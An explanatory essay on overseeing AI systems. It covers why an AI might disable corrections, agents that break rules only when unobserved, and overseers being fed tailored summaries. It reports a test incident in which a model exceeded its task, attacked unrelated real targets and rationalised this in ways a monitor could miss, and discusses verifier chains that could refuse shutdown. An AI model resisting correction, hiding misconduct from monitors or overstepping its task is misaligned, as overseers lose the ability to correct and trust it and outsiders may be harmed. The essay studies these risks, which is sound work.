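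The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes why a system might resist its overseer's corrections. Suppose the system keeps an estimate of what people want and always takes the action that scores best by its current estimate. If someone corrects the estimate, the system will work towards something different, which counts as a loss by the current estimate. Disabling the part that accepts corrections may therefore score highly. An autopilot on a heading of 270 degrees turns to 180 when the pilot turns the knob, without working out whether the turn would be a loss.

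An autopilot also can't detect whether anyone is watching, which makes it much easier to inspect. If it makes a certain error on 1 percent of flights, an inspector who observes 1,000 flights will see the error about ten times. But if an AI agent breaks a rule in 1 percent of its tasks, and only when it finds no sign of an inspection, the inspector could observe a million tasks and see nothing wrong. In this respect, an AI agent can be more like a pilot than an autopilot. French inspectors had a milder form of this problem with Air France's crews.

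Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* names this problem after the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while hiding his drug use. The essay names another problem after King Lear. People who behave well under someone else's power may behave differently once they have the power themselves. A test can hardly reproduce that change, because the testers can still switch the system off.

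Ordinary automation can give its overseer a false picture too. The altitude display that Degani and Heymann studied omitted a fact that pilots needed, but it omitted the same fact for every pilot, and a designer could add it. An AI agent writes the summary that its overseer reads, and can tailor it to what that person is likely to accept. This can be deliberate deception, but it can also result from training on the approval of tired reviewers.

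### A model whose answers did not predict its conduct

Executives and patients learn about experts partly by questioning them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has tested how well this works with an AI model. In July 2026 it was measuring the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was deliberately on and the usual safeguards against misuse were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The worst was an attack on an unrelated software project. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

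Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the worst case in a simulation. They stopped the model just before a harmful step and edited the notes from which it would resume work, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

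With about four of these additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its task. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. An overseer who relied on an interview would have found its judgement sound and wrongly expected it to stop.

A direct prohibition worked much better than the facts did. When the researchers added a section to the notes explicitly ruling out an attack, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. This helps an overseer who knows what to forbid, but the rule still failed 12 percent of the time, so it is a poor substitute for cutting off access.

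The model often justified its actions by stating, on weak evidence, that its target was simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's maintainer was an AI, though human programmers keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured whatever reasoning led to finished tasks, but concede that their evidence is indirect. Such reasoning makes a harmful act look permissible, so it can mislead anyone who monitors the model by reading it. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

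Six of the seven models in this part of the investigation often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. In a wider set of simulated tests, newer Anthropic models attacked less often than Mythos 5. But they also recognised much more often that they might be in an alignment test, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers therefore can't be confident that the newer models would behave better when they didn't suspect a test.

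These were all hacking exercises, so the results don't show how often a model's answers and conduct differ in ordinary work. They do weaken the comparison with executives, who usually assume that what an expert says would be wrong is some guide to what the expert will do. But the incident supports Lee's advice about least privilege. The model could reach real people only because the test gave it internet access, and the institute now says that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves.

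### When people are still choosing the destination

Shah starts with the case for feedback. A self-driving car without sensors could get from San Francisco to Los Angeles only if its designers predicted the weather, every other car and the friction at each point on the road. A car with sensors can follow a rough plan and correct its errors on the way. People could likewise correct an AI system as they go, without specifying in advance what it should do in every situation. But Shah points out that people who steer advanced AI may not have as clear an aim as a passenger on a flight to Denver, who knows where the plane should land.

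But the car's designers know that it is supposed to reach Los Angeles, whereas people are still working out what they want from AI. Their corrections can be wrong, and a system that influences their opinions can also influence their corrections. So overseers, unlike pilots, also have to protect the way they form their aims.

Lee's executive, who remembers a missing requirement when she sees the blueprint, is also learning what she wants. That does no harm if she remembers before construction starts. Shah is fairly optimistic about harder cases, where an AI system needs answers that people can't give. In Shah's view, people will probably have settled the simpler questions by then, including the ones that matter most for avoiding catastrophe, and AI tools could help with the rest. This seems reasonable when the system asks the question, but failing to ask even a simple one can still lead to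 disaster.

### The fusion power generator

In Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), someone asks a future language model, GPT-N, to design a cheap fusion generator that an amateur could build in a garage. The generator works as promised, and its owner shares the plans online without ever asking whether the design would make it easy to build a bomb. It would, and GPT-N would have answered truthfully if asked, but the plans are now public and cannot be withdrawn.

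GPT-N has not malfunctioned, lied or pursued an aim of its own. Even a complete model of the system would not have saved the owner. The owner could use such a model to find that GPT-N answers "yes" to a question about bombs, but only if the owner were already thinking about bombs. The owner did not know the generator's other uses or what strangers might do with the plans. The scenario therefore supports the claim that an overseer must understand the wider context.

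This case also reverses a pilot's usual advantage over an autopilot, because the machine held the vital fact and the human didn't know that it mattered. Leveson would want somebody in the organisation to pass the fact on, but nobody had it.

The owner might not have needed much knowledge to avoid the disaster. Anyone can ask "What is the worst thing someone could do with this?" without studying physics, and a review like the ones Lee describes would probably include that question. Wentworth thinks safety can't depend on users asking the right questions. Powerful AI is most valuable for problems that are too complicated for people, which are also the ones where they are least likely to know the dangers.

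Wentworth would therefore give more of the job to designers. He tells of an aircraft, possibly the B-52, in which identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear sat side by side. Pilots kept retracting the gear as they came in to land, until someone attached a small rubber wheel to the gear lever. A designer can solve such a problem once, so that users don't have to get it right every time. If each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overlooking a vital question, the probability that at least one of them overlooks it is about 63 percent after 1,000 independent uses (1 − 0.999^1000) and more than 99 percent after 5,000.

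In the comments, Shah found this too pessimistic. Accident rates have fallen for centuries as people have learned from mistakes, and they could keep falling. If the risk of disaster is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, the total risk over all future years stays below 2 percent. Shah thinks people can reasonably handle some of the safety work until AI systems can do most of it. However, people learn fastest from accidents they can recover from, and they could not recover from the publication of the generator's plans.

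Another commenter, Donald Hobson, argued that a model trained to imitate human writing could be especially bad at giving warnings. Suppose 99 percent of people who invented such a generator would notice the danger and keep quiet, while 1 percent would miss it and publish. Every published design would then come from someone who missed the danger. A model that predicts how such an article continues would imitate those people and leave out the warning.

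Abram Demski proposed that an AI system should help only when it believes that the user both wants the result and understands what it will lead to. Under this rule, GPT-N would have mentioned the bomb before handing over the plans. This is probably the most direct remedy. It lets the overseer know less, but requires more trust that the AI will recognise which consequences people would care about and describe them honestly.

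Another objection is that the scenario is about misuse rather than misaligned AI, so the remedy is to restrict who can use dangerous models and for what. Such restrictions would help against someone who sets out to build a bomb, but the owner of the generator only wanted cheap electricity and would presumably have kept the plans private after hearing one more fact.

### Chains of overseers

If people can't check a far more capable AI themselves, they could use other AIs to check it. *Chaining God* (Armstrong, 2008) proposes a series of AIs, each more advanced than the one before. People would check the first, which they could still understand, and each AI would check the next. In a talk abstract, Armstrong described this as replacing the hard problem of making AI friendly with the "somewhat easier problem of trust".

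*daisy chaining epsilon step verifiers*, a question on LessWrong, restates the idea as a formula:

I(n) = H + n × e

Here H is human intelligence, I(n) is the intelligence of the nth system, and e is a small step. Nobody has to judge anything more than e above their own level.

Smaller steps make each check easier but require more checks. Suppose 20 steps cover the whole gap, each check has a 0.5 percent chance of failing, and the failures are independent. All 20 checks then succeed with probability 0.995^20, or about 90 percent. With 200 steps, each a tenth of the size, the whole process becomes more reliable only if the failure rate per check falls to less than a tenth of what it was. If the rate stays at 0.5 percent because some failures don't depend on step size, all 200 checks succeed only about 37 percent of the time.

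Dishonesty may be hard to spot even when the capability gap is tiny. The questioner later concluded that the scheme works only if verifying is easier than deceiving, and doubted that it is. People often can't tell whether someone less intelligent is lying unless they can collect outside evidence. An AI in the chain would face this difficulty with a successor more capable than itself, and might have little outside evidence about the successor's aims.

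*AGI Chaining*, on the Alignment Forum, lists several ways the chain could fail that Armstrong considered. If any AI reports that another is untrustworthy, or if the chain passes its checks and still behaves badly, people should start over. If the chain refuses to be shut down and can stop them from doing it, they can only negotiate. If the chain breaks invisibly, "we're probably doomed".

The precautions also slow progress. Each AI can improve only as far as its predecessor can understand, and every restart goes back to a system simple enough for people to follow. Developers who skipped the checks would presumably advance faster. Armstrong expected that the AIs in a chain might also eventually report that checking slows them down too much for further progress. People would then have to accept either that limit or an AI that nobody had verified.

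People cannot easily rule out an unnoticed break in the chain, because they examine only the first AI and rely on reports about the others. If the fifth AI wrongly approves the sixth, the sixth may approve a seventh that shares its aims, and every later report will look normal. The links may also fail together. If developers train all the AIs by the same method, a flaw in it can affect both an AI and the one that examines it.
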